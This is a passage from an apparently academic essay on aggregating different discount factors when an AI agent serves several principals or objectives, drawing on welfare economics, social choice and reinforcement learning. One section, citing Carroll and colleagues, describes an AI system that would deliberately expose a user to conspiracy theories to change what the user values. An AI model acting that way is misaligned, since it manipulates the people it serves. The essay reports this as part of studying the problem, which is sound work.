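- individual one-period utilities that are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of some of them reproduces another;
- individual discounting in which the factor for one more step of delay never falls as the delay grows and stays bounded, so that it approaches a limit, the person's long-run discount factor;
- a planner who discounts exponentially and whose one-period utility is an average of the individual ones, with any positive weights.

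If the planner's discount factor is higher than every individual's long-run factor, the planner satisfies intergenerational Pareto and gives everyone a positive weight. If it is lower than the highest of those factors, the planner violates intergenerational Pareto whenever the horizon is long enough. When individuals discount exponentially, the planner meets both conditions at any finite horizon if and only if its factor exceeds every individual's. The theorem also extends to an infinite horizon, provided the planner's factor is below 1.

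The argument for exponential discounters is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximises a weighted sum of everyone's values. Let λᵢ be the share of person i's utility in the planner's one-period utility. Only the present generation cares about the present period, so λᵢ must also be the weight on person i today. In the next period the planner gives i's kind of utility a weight of γ₀λᵢ, where γ₀ is the planner's discount factor. Today's person i contributes λᵢγᵢ of that, and i's successor contributes the rest, ω:

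γ₀λᵢ = λᵢγᵢ + ω

Since ω is positive, γ₀ must be greater than γᵢ for every person i. Linear independence forces the weights to match person by person instead of only in total.

For example, suppose the impatient principal cares only about parks and the patient one only about libraries. A plan gives up 0.75 units of library value now for 1 unit in the next period. The patient principal gains 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, the patient principal's successor gains 1, and nobody else is affected. A planner with a discount factor of 0.65 rejects the plan because 0.65 is less than 0.75, even though everyone affected in every generation would gain. If both principals cared about libraries, the impatient one would lose 0.25, and the plan would no longer have unanimous support.

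When all principals share one utility function, discount exponentially and face a finite horizon, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient of them. For principals with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, a planner's factor of 0.65 is then acceptable. Any small difference in tastes that makes their utilities independent raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. With an infinite horizon, the threshold is 0.8 even if their tastes are the same.

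Feng and Ke take their theorem to support a social discount rate close to zero, such as the one Nicholas Stern used in a 2007 review of climate policy. But the theorem only sets a lower limit on the planner's patience, and leaves open how far above it the planner should be. The limit depends entirely on the most patient person in the group, so one unusually patient member can raise it for everyone. A planner above the limit will also often overrule the living. For example, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would refuse a gain of 0.85 now in exchange for a loss of 1 in the next period, though principals with factors of 0.5 and 0.8 would both accept. A planner who used the average of the principals' factors would never refuse a trade between two dates that all of them would accept, provided they value the payoffs identically. Feng and Ke justify overruling the living on the grounds that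 the people who would bear the loss also have a say.

### The philosophical case against pure time preference

Many philosophers and economists reach a similar conclusion without counting anybody's preferences. They reject pure time preference, which means valuing well-being less merely because it comes later. They may still discount money, because people may be richer in future or may not be there to receive it. Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and many current authors among those who have held this view. Their basic argument appeals to impartiality. If curing a headache does a person a certain amount of good, the value of the cure should not depend on the year in which it happens.

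Tyler Cowen, in an argument Greaves sets out, uses a Pareto principle against discounting. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and would not affect anyone else in either case. Living later is better for her and worse for nobody, but a planner with a positive rate of pure time preference may rank it as worse. A planner who refuses to discount can therefore claim to respect a Pareto principle about how well people's lives go, while giving up the one about what people prefer.

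Kenneth Arrow objected to a zero discount rate. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require the present generation to save more than two-thirds of its income for people who will probably be richer. Critics reply that this result depends on his other assumptions, such as how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Arrow also held that it is permissible for people to favour their own generation, as it is to favour their families. Some philosophers agree, but think this permission limits what morality can demand and should not affect how we measure the goodness of an outcome.

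The mathematical objection to γ = 1 is that a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so we can't rank them by their sums. Greaves reports Partha Dasgupta's answer that an arbitrarily small positive discount rate is enough to avoid this in principle. A small enough rate would leave well-being a thousand years away with almost its full value.

If the impartialists are right, their time preference is the "objective" one whose existence Pitis leaves open. The agent could then impose it on every principal, just as it imposes one set of probabilities. But discount factors can't be checked against observations the way probabilities can. If a principal overestimates the chance of rain, the agent can show that the principal's forecasts have been wrong. To convince a principal with γ = 0.8 that the right number is 0.9, the agent would have to rely on a moral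 argument, which some principals will reject.

### Paternalism

Billot and Qu call imposing a factor near 1 paternalistic and contrary to the spirit of democracy, because it largely ignores what individuals want. Averaging is less paternalistic, but the same objection applies whenever it blocks something that every principal would choose.

One possible answer comes from Broome (1991), who in *Weighing Goods* calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. Preferences bear on what should come about in a democracy, while the general good depends on what is good for individuals. Mongin makes the same distinction with a smoker who prefers to continue although stopping would be better on the whole. An agent whose task is to promote people's good can therefore override their impatience without failing at it. But this answer defends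 the agent's paternalism as sometimes right rather than denying it, and principals who hired an agent to do what they want would have reason to complain.

A better answer depends on who bears the consequences. If the two principals would bear the loss of 130 themselves, their discount factors reflect how they want their own lives to go, and refusing the project leaves both worse off by their own standards. If other people would bear it, the same discount factors reflect opinions about how much those people's losses matter. The principals have no special authority on that question, so an agent that disagrees with them is protecting third parties rather than being paternalistic.

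Ramsey seems to have distinguished between personal and public discount rates. In 1928 he condemned discounting later enjoyments as ethically indefensible, but he had taken a more relaxed view of the distant future in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the 1928 paper concerned the public one.

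Democrats may object that a government should follow its citizens' opinions, including their opinions about other people's futures. Greaves describes an argument of this kind that starts from the fact that people discount future well-being. The argument works best if the government may count only present citizens. If future people's own preferences count as well, the disagreement may narrow. *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism* models people who differ in how much they care about later generations but judge each generation's well-being by that generation's own preferences. They all agree on the long-run discount rate, but not on the rate for the near future, where most agents make most of their decisions.

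The distinction would often apply within a single agent's work. The household robot that Pitis imagines would have little reason to correct a couple's impatience when they ask it to plan their holidays. If they ask it to manage money set aside for their child, their impatience affects someone else's life, and the robot has a stronger reason to use a discount factor that neither parent chose. When the objectives are subgoals such as work and play, imposing one discount factor may not overrule anybody, especially if the designer chose the subgoals' discount factors only as training settings.

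## Fourth position: keep the objectives separate

The first three positions give each plan a single score. People who hold the fourth think the agent should keep one score for each objective and accept that it cannot always rank one plan above another. In the work-and-play example, "play once, then work" is worth 0.50 for play and 2.70 for work, while "work forever" is worth 0 for play and 3.00 for work. Each plan is better for one objective, and on this view there may be no fact about which is better overall.

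One reason to keep the objectives separate is that nobody may know the right weights. Weitzman's survey of economists included a separate group of 50 leading figures. Chambers and Echenique point out in the working paper *On Multiple Discount Rates* that this group disagreed about as much as everyone else, with an average discount rate of 4.09% and a standard deviation of 3.07%. To use a weighted sum, somebody has to make up one precise number despite that disagreement.

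Separate scores are also consistent over time. Each objective has its own constant γ, so a plan that scores higher than another on every objective today will still do so tomorrow. An agent that ranks one plan above another only when all the objectives agree satisfies the Pareto condition and never reverses its rankings, and it needs no memory. It gives up only a complete ranking, since it leaves plans unranked when the objectives disagree.

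But the agent still has to act when the objectives disagree, and whatever determines its choice might bring back the weights or the reversals that keeping separate scores was supposed to avoid.

### Unanimity across discount rates

Suppose two principals with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 consider projects that cost 10 now and pay off one step later.

| Payoff | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.8 | Unanimous judgement |
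|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +2.5 | +10 | do it |
| 15 | −2.5 | +2 | none |
| 12 | −4 | −0.4 | don't do it |

The principals disagree about any payoff between 12.5 and 20. This undecided range grows much wider over long periods. When Chambers and Echenique wrote, the US Office of Management and Budget recommended rates between 1% and 7% for costs and benefits that span generations. A project that costs $1 now and pays off in a century is worth doing at some of those rates but not others if it returns between about $2.70 and $868.

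Unanimity can still settle some complicated cases. Everybody who discounts exponentially welcomes an extra unit of utility, and everybody welcomes moving a unit one step earlier, a change of (1, −1). Moving that improvement itself one step earlier gives (1, −2, 1), which is worth (1 − γ)². Repeating the process gives (1, −3, 3, −1), worth (1 − γ)³, and so on. Chambers and Echenique prove that these changes, delayed and scaled as needed, are the building blocks of everything on which all discount factors from 0 to 1 agree. Any stream that is worth at least zero at all of them is a sum of such changes, or the limit of such sums. For example, the stream (1, 4, 2, −7, 6, −2) is worth

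4γ + (1 − γ³) + 2γ²(1 − γ)³

No term is negative, so everyone would accept the stream despite its losses of 7 and 2. *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (2020) extends the result to narrower ranges of discount factors.

The +42, −130, +100 project has unanimous support if only the principals' own discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 count, but not if every factor between them counts too. Chambers and Echenique's theory allows either. Counting only the principals' factors seems right if those factors reflect what two people want. If they are two estimates of a correct factor that nobody knows, the factors in between should count as well.

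An agent that treats options as interchangeable when the people it acts for disagree about them can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Constantine (γ = 0.5) and Patience (γ = 0.8) are due 10 units now, and someone offers 15 units one step later instead. The 15 units are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, so they disagree, and their agent might accept. If the next offer is 9 units now in place of the 15, they disagree again, and the agent might accept that too. They would then end up with 9 units now instead of 10.

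The agent can avoid this by keeping the current arrangement unless everyone prefers a change. Chambers and Echenique acknowledge that the unanimity criterion leads to this kind of status quo bias. A couple keeps whichever of the 10 or the 15 it starts with, so the starting point determines the choice in place of the missing weights. If the default is to do nothing, the most impatient person can veto any project that requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit. If the default is to go ahead, the most patient person can veto cancelling it.

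### Rules that use every rate and still rank everything

The published version, *On Multiple Discount Rates* (2018), deals with rules that take in a whole set of discount factors but always give an answer. As Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* explains, Chambers and Echenique have in mind a government whose expert advisers each use a different rate. Apart from continuity, they start with three axioms:

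- **Unanimity**: if every expert ranks one stream above another, so does the government.
- **Co-cardinality**: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every period, does not change the ranking.
- **Convexity**: if two streams are each at least as good as some constant stream, so is any mixture of them. This favours smoother streams.

A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it is multi-utilitarian. A multi-utilitarian government considers several ways of weighting the experts, calculates a weighted average for each, and judges a stream by the lowest result.

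Two further axioms lead to simpler rules. If adding the same stream to both options never changes their ranking, the government must use a single set of weights, which is the utilitarian rule. The other axiom concerns a constant status quo. If switching to a new stream now would be exactly as good as keeping the status quo, then so would switching later, or any mixture of switching now and later. With a technical condition that the future always matters, this gives the maxmin rule, which judges a stream by the expert who values it least:

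U(x) = min over γ of (1 − γ)(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …)

As before, the factor 1 − γ puts everyone on the same scale.

When the alternative is to do nothing, maxmin reduces to unanimity, accepting a project exactly when every expert does. Delaying the project multiplies each expert's total by a positive number, so it cannot change the decision. Delay can change the utilitarian rule's decision. In a 2017 talk, Chambers and Echenique gave the example of two equally weighted experts with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.9. Their average narrowly favours gaining 1 now and losing 5.55 a step later but opposes the same trade nine steps from now, while maxmin opposes it at both dates.

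Under maxmin, a government can still reverse its choice when it compares two active plans. Suppose the experts' factors are 0.2 and 0.8, and the choice is between 1 unit at step 1 and 2 units at step 2. At step 0, the lowest scores are 0.16 for taking the 1 unit and 0.064 for waiting, so the government plans to take the 1 unit. At step 1, the lowest scores are 0.20 and 0.32, so it waits. The government becomes more patient as the date approaches, which is the opposite of present bias but still time inconsistent.

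Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, let the government trust some rates more than others. They add a penalty c(γ) to each expert's score before taking the minimum, so an expert with a high penalty rarely determines the result. For the project that costs 10 and pays 15, the scaled scores are −1.25 at γ = 0.5 and +0.4 at γ = 0.8, so maxmin rejects it. With a penalty of 1.5 on the impatient expert and none on the other, the scores become +0.25 and +0.4, and the government accepts. But it would reject the same project at ten times the size, because the impatient expert's score would be −12.5 + 1.5 = −11. Dong-Xuan and Bich state that someone who uses their rule is time inconsistent. All these complete rules let the government act, but they give up the main advantage of keeping the scores separate.

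### Maximise one objective and guarantee the others a minimum

An agent can also maximise one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold. Suppose it maximises work but must keep the value of play at 0.6 or more. Playing today gives up 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 units of work per unit of play, and this ratio is multiplied by 1.8 with each day's delay, so the agent should play as early as possible. Playing on the first day provides 0.5, and the remaining 0.1 is 40% of what playing on the second day would provide. The agent should play on the first day, play on the second with probability 0.4, and work from then on.

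Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) that an optimal policy of this form exists whenever the agent can meet the constraints, even if each objective has its own discount factor. As in the problem without constraints, the policy depends on the time only up to some date. It may also choose at random, but only until then. Randomisation adds at most one extra action per constraint, and the example here has one constraint and a policy that uses one coin toss.

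Both the clock and the coin are valuable in this example:

| What the agent can use | Best policy that gives play at least 0.6 | Value of work |
|---|---|---|
| clock and coin | play, then toss the coin, then work | 2.59 |
| clock only | play on days 1 and 3, otherwise work | 2.46 |
| coin only | play each day with probability 0.6 | 1.20 |
| neither | play every day | 0 |

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that when all the objectives have the same discount factor, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and not on the time. This policy may have to randomize forever, but it needs at most one extra action for each constraint, beyond one action per state. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) allows several discount factors but searches only for policies that neither depend on time nor randomize.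 Such policies are simpler to carry out, but the loss can be severe, as the last row shows.

The threshold in effect sets a weight. An agent that maximised work plus 1.08 times play would also play on the first day, be indifferent on the second, and work from the third. Every threshold below 1 in this example corresponds to some weight. The two approaches produce different plans when circumstances change. If the reward for a day of work doubled to 0.6, an agent with a fixed weight of 1.08 would never play, while the constrained agent would keep to the same plan. Principals may also find it easier to name a minimum than a weight.

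A threshold doesn't solve the problem of time, though. If the agent applied the threshold of 0.6 afresh each morning, it would have to play every morning, because all the later days together can provide only 0.5. To avoid this, it has to hold to its first plan by remembering the date or how much of play's minimum remains to be met. The minimum is also guaranteed only on average. Play gets 0.75 if the coin favours it and 0.5 if not, so it falls short 60% of the time.

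### Voting cycles

The agent could instead let the objectives or principals vote, which requires no weights beyond one vote each. If voters differ only in patience, one might expect the voter with the median discount factor to decide every vote. Jackson and Yariv show that this is wrong, using three voters with factors of 0, 1/2 and 1. The same pattern can arise with less extreme voters, who here have factors of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8:

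| Option | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.65 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project A: +42, −130, +100 | +2 | −0.25 | +2 |
| Project B: +48, −130, +86 | +4.5 | −0.17 | −0.96 |

The impatient and patient voters prefer A to no project. The impatient and median voters prefer B to A, because B pays more up front. The median and patient voters prefer no project to B. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

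Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces a cycle among some streams whenever there are at least three voters with the same one-period utility and no majority shares a discount factor. This happens because streams can vary in many ways. With three dates and three different discount factors, we can choose each voter's gain or loss from a small change to a stream by solving three equations in three unknowns, so any two voters can form a majority against the third. Jackson and Yariv extend the result to supermajority and weighted voting. In general, a voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator leads to cycles unless the available streams are severely restricted.

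One useful restriction is to vote only on trades between two fixed dates. The difference in value between any two options then changes sign at most once as γ rises, so the median voter is always on the winning side and there are no cycles.

Without such a restriction, the order of votes determines the outcome. If the voters first compare A with no project and then compare the winner with B, they end up with B. If they start with B against no project, they end up with A, and if they start with A against B, they end up with no project. Of the methods here, voting seems to me the most vulnerable to the objection, because whoever sets the order can choose among the three outcomes, and that person's preferences may have nothing to do with the voters'.

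### Vector rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this debate. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver et al., 2021) argued that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) replied that agents need a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, and that relying on a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

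The agent can calculate such a vector even when the discount factors differ, by running one Bellman recursion for play with γ = 0.5 and another for work with γ = 0.9. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method of this kind for a single stream of rewards. The agent updates several statistics at each step and combines them only at the end. To maximise the average reward, for example, it tracks the number of rewards and their sum, then divides the sum by the number.

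The difficulty comes when the agent uses the combined number to choose. Suppose the last step adds the play and work values. An agent that keeps only the continuation that is best from tomorrow on will discard "work forever", which it needs after playing today. So it must keep every continuation unless another is better on both objectives, and in a large problem there may be a great many.

The agent could then show the surviving plans to its principals and let them choose. This keeps the weights out of the agent, but the principals still have to settle their disagreement. An agent that acts thousands of times a day also cannot ask about every action, so it would have to ask about whole policies. If the principals choose a policy and the agent follows it, they have committed themselves to that first choice. If the agent asks again later, they may choose differently.

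## Should past decisions bind later ones?

An agent that lets its principals choose a plan must still decide what to do if they, or their successors, would later choose differently. It can keep the original plan or make a new one using the original weights. Millner and Heal think the better model depends on whether the same people are affected throughout, and give two cases to show why.

### The twins' inheritance

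Ada and Bertha are identical twins, single, childless and equally wealthy, but Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner has to divide an inheritance between them and gives each sister half, to spend as she pleases.

A time-consistent planner never needs to revisit this decision. Now suppose the planner is time invariant and returns ten years later, when Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved. The planner disregards what Ada has already enjoyed, because it can't be changed, and so treats the sisters as being in the same position as before. It therefore divides the remaining money equally, taking some from Bertha to give to Ada.

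Suppose each sister receives £100,000, money earns no interest, and utility is logarithmic. A sister with a yearly discount factor of γ then spends a fraction 1 − γ of her remaining money each year. If γ is 0.8 for Ada and 0.95 for Bertha, they have about £10,700 and £59,900 left after ten years. The returning planner moves £24,600 from Bertha to Ada. If Bertha had expected this, she would have had reason to spend faster, because half of every extra pound she kept would go to her sister.

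The equal split corresponds to starting weights of 0.2 for Ada and 0.05 for Bertha. A planner who follows the updating rule would take nothing from either sister, because after ten years of updating, the best division of the remaining money is what each already has. In *Collective intertemporal choice*, an earlier working paper, Millner and Heal modelled common resources and public goods more generally. Time-consistent planners achieved the best outcome by their own standard, while time-invariant planners did not. Giving people property rights over a common resource could work better than a time-invariant planner.

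Millner and Heal expect most people to feel that Ada should take responsibility for her spending and that Bertha should not be penalized for her thrift. They offer two possible justifications. One is that people may still benefit from remembering past pleasures, although their choices cannot reveal this. The other is that the date of the bequest may be the right starting point for judging what each sister has received.

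But this intuition depends on what Ada did with her money, which doesn't affect the weights under the updating rule. Suppose a legal dispute had kept both sisters from spending any of the inheritance for ten years. Ada's weight would still have fallen relative to Bertha's, and under the rule Ada would now get about £30,400 of the £200,000 and Bertha the rest. Many people who side with Bertha in the original case would probably side with Ada in this one. The twins case is therefore stronger support for letting each sister keep her own share than for the updating rule.

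### The nation that finds oil

In the second case, a nation discovers an oil deposit large enough to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens are "avaricious" and favour a high discount rate between generations, while others are "benevolent" and favour a low one. The citizens alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

Suppose the two groups are equally large, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per generation, and get logarithmic utility from public spending. With equal weights, every generation extracts one-sixth of the remaining oil. The first generation would like its successors to extract a smaller fraction, falling towards one-tenth, which would leave 29% of the deposit after ten generations. But each generation applies equal weights afresh, so only 16% is left.

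Millner and Heal think time invariance is a more realistic description of this case, because past and future generations take no part in the decision and each new generation trades off its members' opinions in the same way. In the twins case, by contrast, both sisters are present throughout, and Bertha can object when the planner tries to take her savings. Time invariance also requires the mix of opinions to stay the same. If benevolent citizens came to hold three-quarters of the weight, for example, extraction would fall to one-eighth.

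This claim is about how nations are likely to behave, and Millner and Heal explicitly do not claim that time invariance is morally right. A purely moral approach, they say, would add up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, using weights chosen on ethical grounds. It would apply people's private discount factors to their own lives but disregard their opinions about how much later generations matter. The resulting plan is time consistent, but living citizens would have to set aside their own views. Millner and Heal add that this is paternalistic if people get satisfaction from expecting their descendants to do well.

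The oil case therefore gives little moral support to the second position. It predicts that successive generations will abandon their predecessors' plans, but they may still be wrong to do so.

### Two descriptions of the same choices

We cannot tell from the sisters' own choices which planner treats them properly. Millner and Heal's lemma shows that the updating rule's shifting weights on people's futures lead to the same decisions as constant weights on their whole lives. Each planner's behaviour can therefore be described in two ways.

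The returning planner gives the sisters' futures constant weights, which amounts to giving Ada's lifetime welfare more and more weight relative to Bertha's. After ten years, Ada's relative weight has risen by a factor of 5.6. A critic who calls this favouritism towards Ada and a defender who calls it equal treatment may disagree only about whether fairness concerns whole lives or just the future, not about what the planner does.

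### The first date as a dictator

The date of the bequest is a natural starting point for the twins, but a software agent's first date may just be the day somebody switched it on. It is less obvious why the agent's preferences on that day should govern every later day.

Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, argued that discounting fails a test of fairness. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, set out the theorem behind this claim. In an endless series of generations, each generation ranks whole streams of outcomes. The social ranking must satisfy Kenneth Arrow's conditions: it must work for any preferences, follow unanimous strict preferences, and rank any two streams using only the generations' rankings of those two. It must also be stationary, so removing the same first-period outcome from two streams cannot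 change their order. Ferejohn and Page proved that any such ranking makes the first generation a dictator. No later generation can be the dictator, because stationarity only allows periods to be removed from the start of a stream.

No such ranking exists, as an example adapted from Bossert and Suzumura's proof shows. Suppose odd-numbered generations want a park in their own period and even-numbered ones want a library. Everyone prefers the stream "park, library, park, library, …" to "library, park, library, park, …". Now put a library at the front of both streams, which moves every outcome one period later. From the second generation on, only the second stream now gives each generation what it wants. The first generation gets a library either way, but suppose it breaks the tie by preferring a park in period three, which the second stream provides. Everyone's preference has then reversed,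 but stationarity requires the social ranking to stay the same.

Bossert and Suzumura blame the stationarity condition, under which the first generation's preferences still count after its period is removed. Their alternative removes the preferences along with the period. If each generation cares only about its own period, and the ranking treats two options as equal whenever every generation is indifferent between them, the only possible rule is then a "chronological dictatorship", in which the first generation decides, the second breaks its ties, and so on. Under this rule, the first generation could burn the entire oil deposit for a trivial benefit.

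Neither theorem applies directly to an agent that follows the updating rule. The agent's ranking is time consistent but not stationary, and it adds up strengths of preference, which Arrow's conditions leave out. A simpler objection does apply, which is that the rule lets the first date decide for all time. As Pitis remarks, this is in a sense just what dynamic consistency means.

The agent could try to avoid this by treating each time step as a separate generation and giving every generation's preferences a positive weight. Pitis argues that this only lengthens the dictatorship. If utilities are bounded and the total has to be finite, the weights of the most distant generations must add up to almost zero. Whenever the combined ranking places one future strictly above another, some finite run of early generations is enough to determine that order, whatever later generations prefer. For example,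 if generation t has a weight of 0.99ᵗ, the first 459 generations hold 99% of the total weight.

Pitis considers this "finite prefix dictatorship" little better than rule by the first period. I think that depends on how long a step is. If each step is a human generation, 459 steps take more than 10,000 years, and a coalition spanning that much time hardly resembles a dictator. For an agent that acts every minute, they take less than eight hours.

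### What happens if the date is irrelevant

Requiring policy to ignore the date creates a different kind of dictator. Arrow described an impossibility theorem about environmental policy, which Milgrom (2024) formalised and completed in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. Arrow believed the date should be irrelevant to policy that begins today, so the theorem considers only policies that depend on the current state alone. If any state can follow any other and no two people have the same discount factor, every efficient policy is one particular person's favourite.

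An efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of people's values. One step later, the policy must also be best for the updated weights, which shift towards more patient people. After many steps, almost all the weight is on the most patient person who had any weight initially. Since the policy can't change with the date, it has to be that person's favourite from the start.

Milgrom defines policies as depending only on the state, but the theorem requires comparing them with plans that also depend on the date. In the work-and-play example, an agent that tosses a coin every day gives play a value of 0.50 and work a value of 1.50. This policy is not optimal for either objective, but no other policy that ignores the date is better for one without being worse for the other. Playing today and working from tomorrow keeps play at 0.50 and raises work to 2.70. Anyone who ignores dates to reject the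 first date's authority must therefore either follow one principal or miss such improvements.

### Resetting the weights every N steps

Pitis proposes two compromises that give the planner's preferences at the first date some authority over later decisions, but not permanent authority. Both work because a planner who discounts the future loses little from changes in the distant future. For example, the procrastinator's first self prefers one day of play followed by 25 days of work to working forever, even if everything after those 26 days is worth nothing.

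Under N-step commitment, the agent follows the updating rule for N steps and then restores the starting weights. In the work-and-play example, it plays for one day after every reset and works on the other days.

| Steps between resets | Value to the first day's planner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| never | 3.20 |

Never resetting is the first position, and resetting at every step is the second. If the agent goes nine or more steps between resets, it does better by the first day's standard than if it worked forever.

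The drawback is a sudden reversal at each reset. A planner on the first day of a period controls the whole period, but a planner on the day before has no influence over the next day. Somebody also has to choose N, and principals who know when the next reset is due have a reason to hurry or delay decisions around it.

### Historical discounting

The second compromise replaces these sudden resets with a gradual loss of influence. Let yᵢ be the current weight on objective i, and let wᵢ(n) be the weight it would have if generation n started afresh. At each step, the agent replaces yᵢ with

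η × (yᵢγᵢ/γ₀) + (1 − η) × wᵢ(n)

where η is between 0 and 1. The first part is the updating rule, and the second brings in the new generation's weights. At η = 1 the agent holds to its first plan, and at η = 0 it applies fresh weights every time.

If preferences stay the same and γ₀ is 0.9, work's weight stays at 1 and the agent plays whenever play's weight is above 0.6. An agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works forever. An agent with η at 0.6 or below plays forever, because play's weight never falls far enough. A high η stops procrastination without the repeated days of play that N-step commitment requires.

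Pitis tests the rule on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play. Over the first ten steps, the starting weights shift from the original play objective to a new one with γ = 0.9. The new objective gives 0.5 for a day of play only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days. Work keeps its weight of 1. The last column shows the value of each outcome under the agent's preferences at the first step.

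| η | What the agent does | Value to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
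| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first planner gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still adopts the new preference after 15 steps, whereas at η = 1 it never does. Under the preferences that hold from step 10 onwards, working forever is worth 3.00, while playing every ten steps from then on would be worth 3.31. If the agent keeps to the first plan, every later planner therefore loses up to 0.31, while the first planner gains less than 0.1 compared with η = 0.90.

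Historical discounting gives up strict time consistency, since new weights keep moving the agent away from its earlier plan. It also makes the choice of γ₀ matter. Under the updating rule, γ₀ affects all the weights equally and never changes a decision, but under historical discounting it determines how much the old weights count relative to the new ones. With unchanged preferences and η = 0.65, for instance, the procrastinator eventually works if γ₀ is 0.9 but plays forever if γ₀ is 1. Pitis offers no principle for choosing γ₀ or η.

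### When principals join or leave

One way to choose η is by how quickly the group of principals changes. Suppose a fraction 1 − η of them leaves at each step, newcomers with the same mix of preferences take their places with fresh weights, and the updating rule applies to those who stay. The total weight on each objective then follows the historical discounting formula exactly. The twins are a group with no turnover, so η = 1. If each generation completely replaces the one before, as in a simple version of the oil case, η = 0. A committee that replaces a tenth of its members every year would have an η of 0.9. This interpretation does not come from Pitis, and somebody must still decide how a newcomer's weight compares with those of existing members.

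Fresh weights for newcomers can also be abused. In the hotel example, Alice waits two years for an expansion that Bob opposes. Suppose Bob sells his share just before it, to a buyer who is equally impatient. If the buyer receives Bob's original weight, the agent cancels the expansion and Alice has waited for nothing. The share would be worth $4.5 million to the buyer instead of $2 million, so Bob could profit from selling it. The agent can prevent this by giving the buyer Bob's current, reduced weight. The plan then remains consistent, because only the total weight behind identical preferences matters. (A 2023 correction by Wei Ma to Millner and Heal makes a related point: their formula for consistent weights is sufficient, but for it to be necessary, an extra assumption is needed, such as that all the discount factors differ.)

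If Bob leaves without a replacement, and the hotel no longer affects him, the agent should expand at once, since Alice is the only owner left. This does not have to break the original plan, which could have included an instruction for that event.

An agent can also keep track of what each principal has received, which would avoid the unfair result in the frozen inheritance. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten meals, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of food and multiplies the counts. If each friend has had two such meals by the first check, the score is 32, but if even one friend has had none, the score is zero. The overall score is the product of the scores from all the checks, so the assistant cannot neglect somebody for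 years and make up for it at the end. Like the first position, this requires memory, but of benefits instead of elapsed time.

### When principals change their minds

A principal who stays may also come to want something different. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a user with health problems who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and help order fast food.

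This is harder than combining the wishes of different people, because the assistant can influence what the user comes to want. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. The user values the first exposure at −100 but, once converted, values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises satisfaction as the user feels it at each moment, it will convert the user whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. If it always uses the user's initial preferences, it has no reason to convert this user, but it would keep supplying the theories forever to someone who already believed them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

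N-step commitment and historical discounting do not distinguish between reasons for a change in preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates people who learn more about what they already wanted from people whose values have changed. It can also be unclear whether a change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who considered fewer features of moral dilemmas in later sessions. An AI system should probably ignore this change if the participants were paying less attention, and follow it if their views had become better formed.

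The user's first request about food also differed from an ordinary preference because it was meant to govern later requests. That seems a good reason to give it more authority than a plan that only happened to come first, though not unlimited authority. An assistant that used historical discounting would refuse to order fast food for a while and then give in, whether the user had received new medical advice or was just hungry.

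## Is a discount factor part of the goal or a tool of training?

The impossibility theorems assume that each discount factor expresses what somebody wants, as it normally does in economics. Rawat describes the economist's discount factor as a fact about preferences, whereas reinforcement learning often treats it as a setting for the user to tune. If a designer gave the play objective a γ of 0.5 only because it made training run more smoothly, nobody loses anything when the agent uses 0.9 instead.

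The two uses are easy to mix up. Tessler and Mannor (2020) note in *Reward Tweaking* that γ was traditionally part of the problem's definition. Deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable when the agent plans far ahead, so researchers began to treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen to make learning work. But changing γ also changes the problem the agent solves, and can change the best policy, as it did for the bus engine.

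One way to tell the uses apart is to ask whether anyone would still insist on the same γ if the agent had unlimited data and computing power.

### Impatience and the risk of ending

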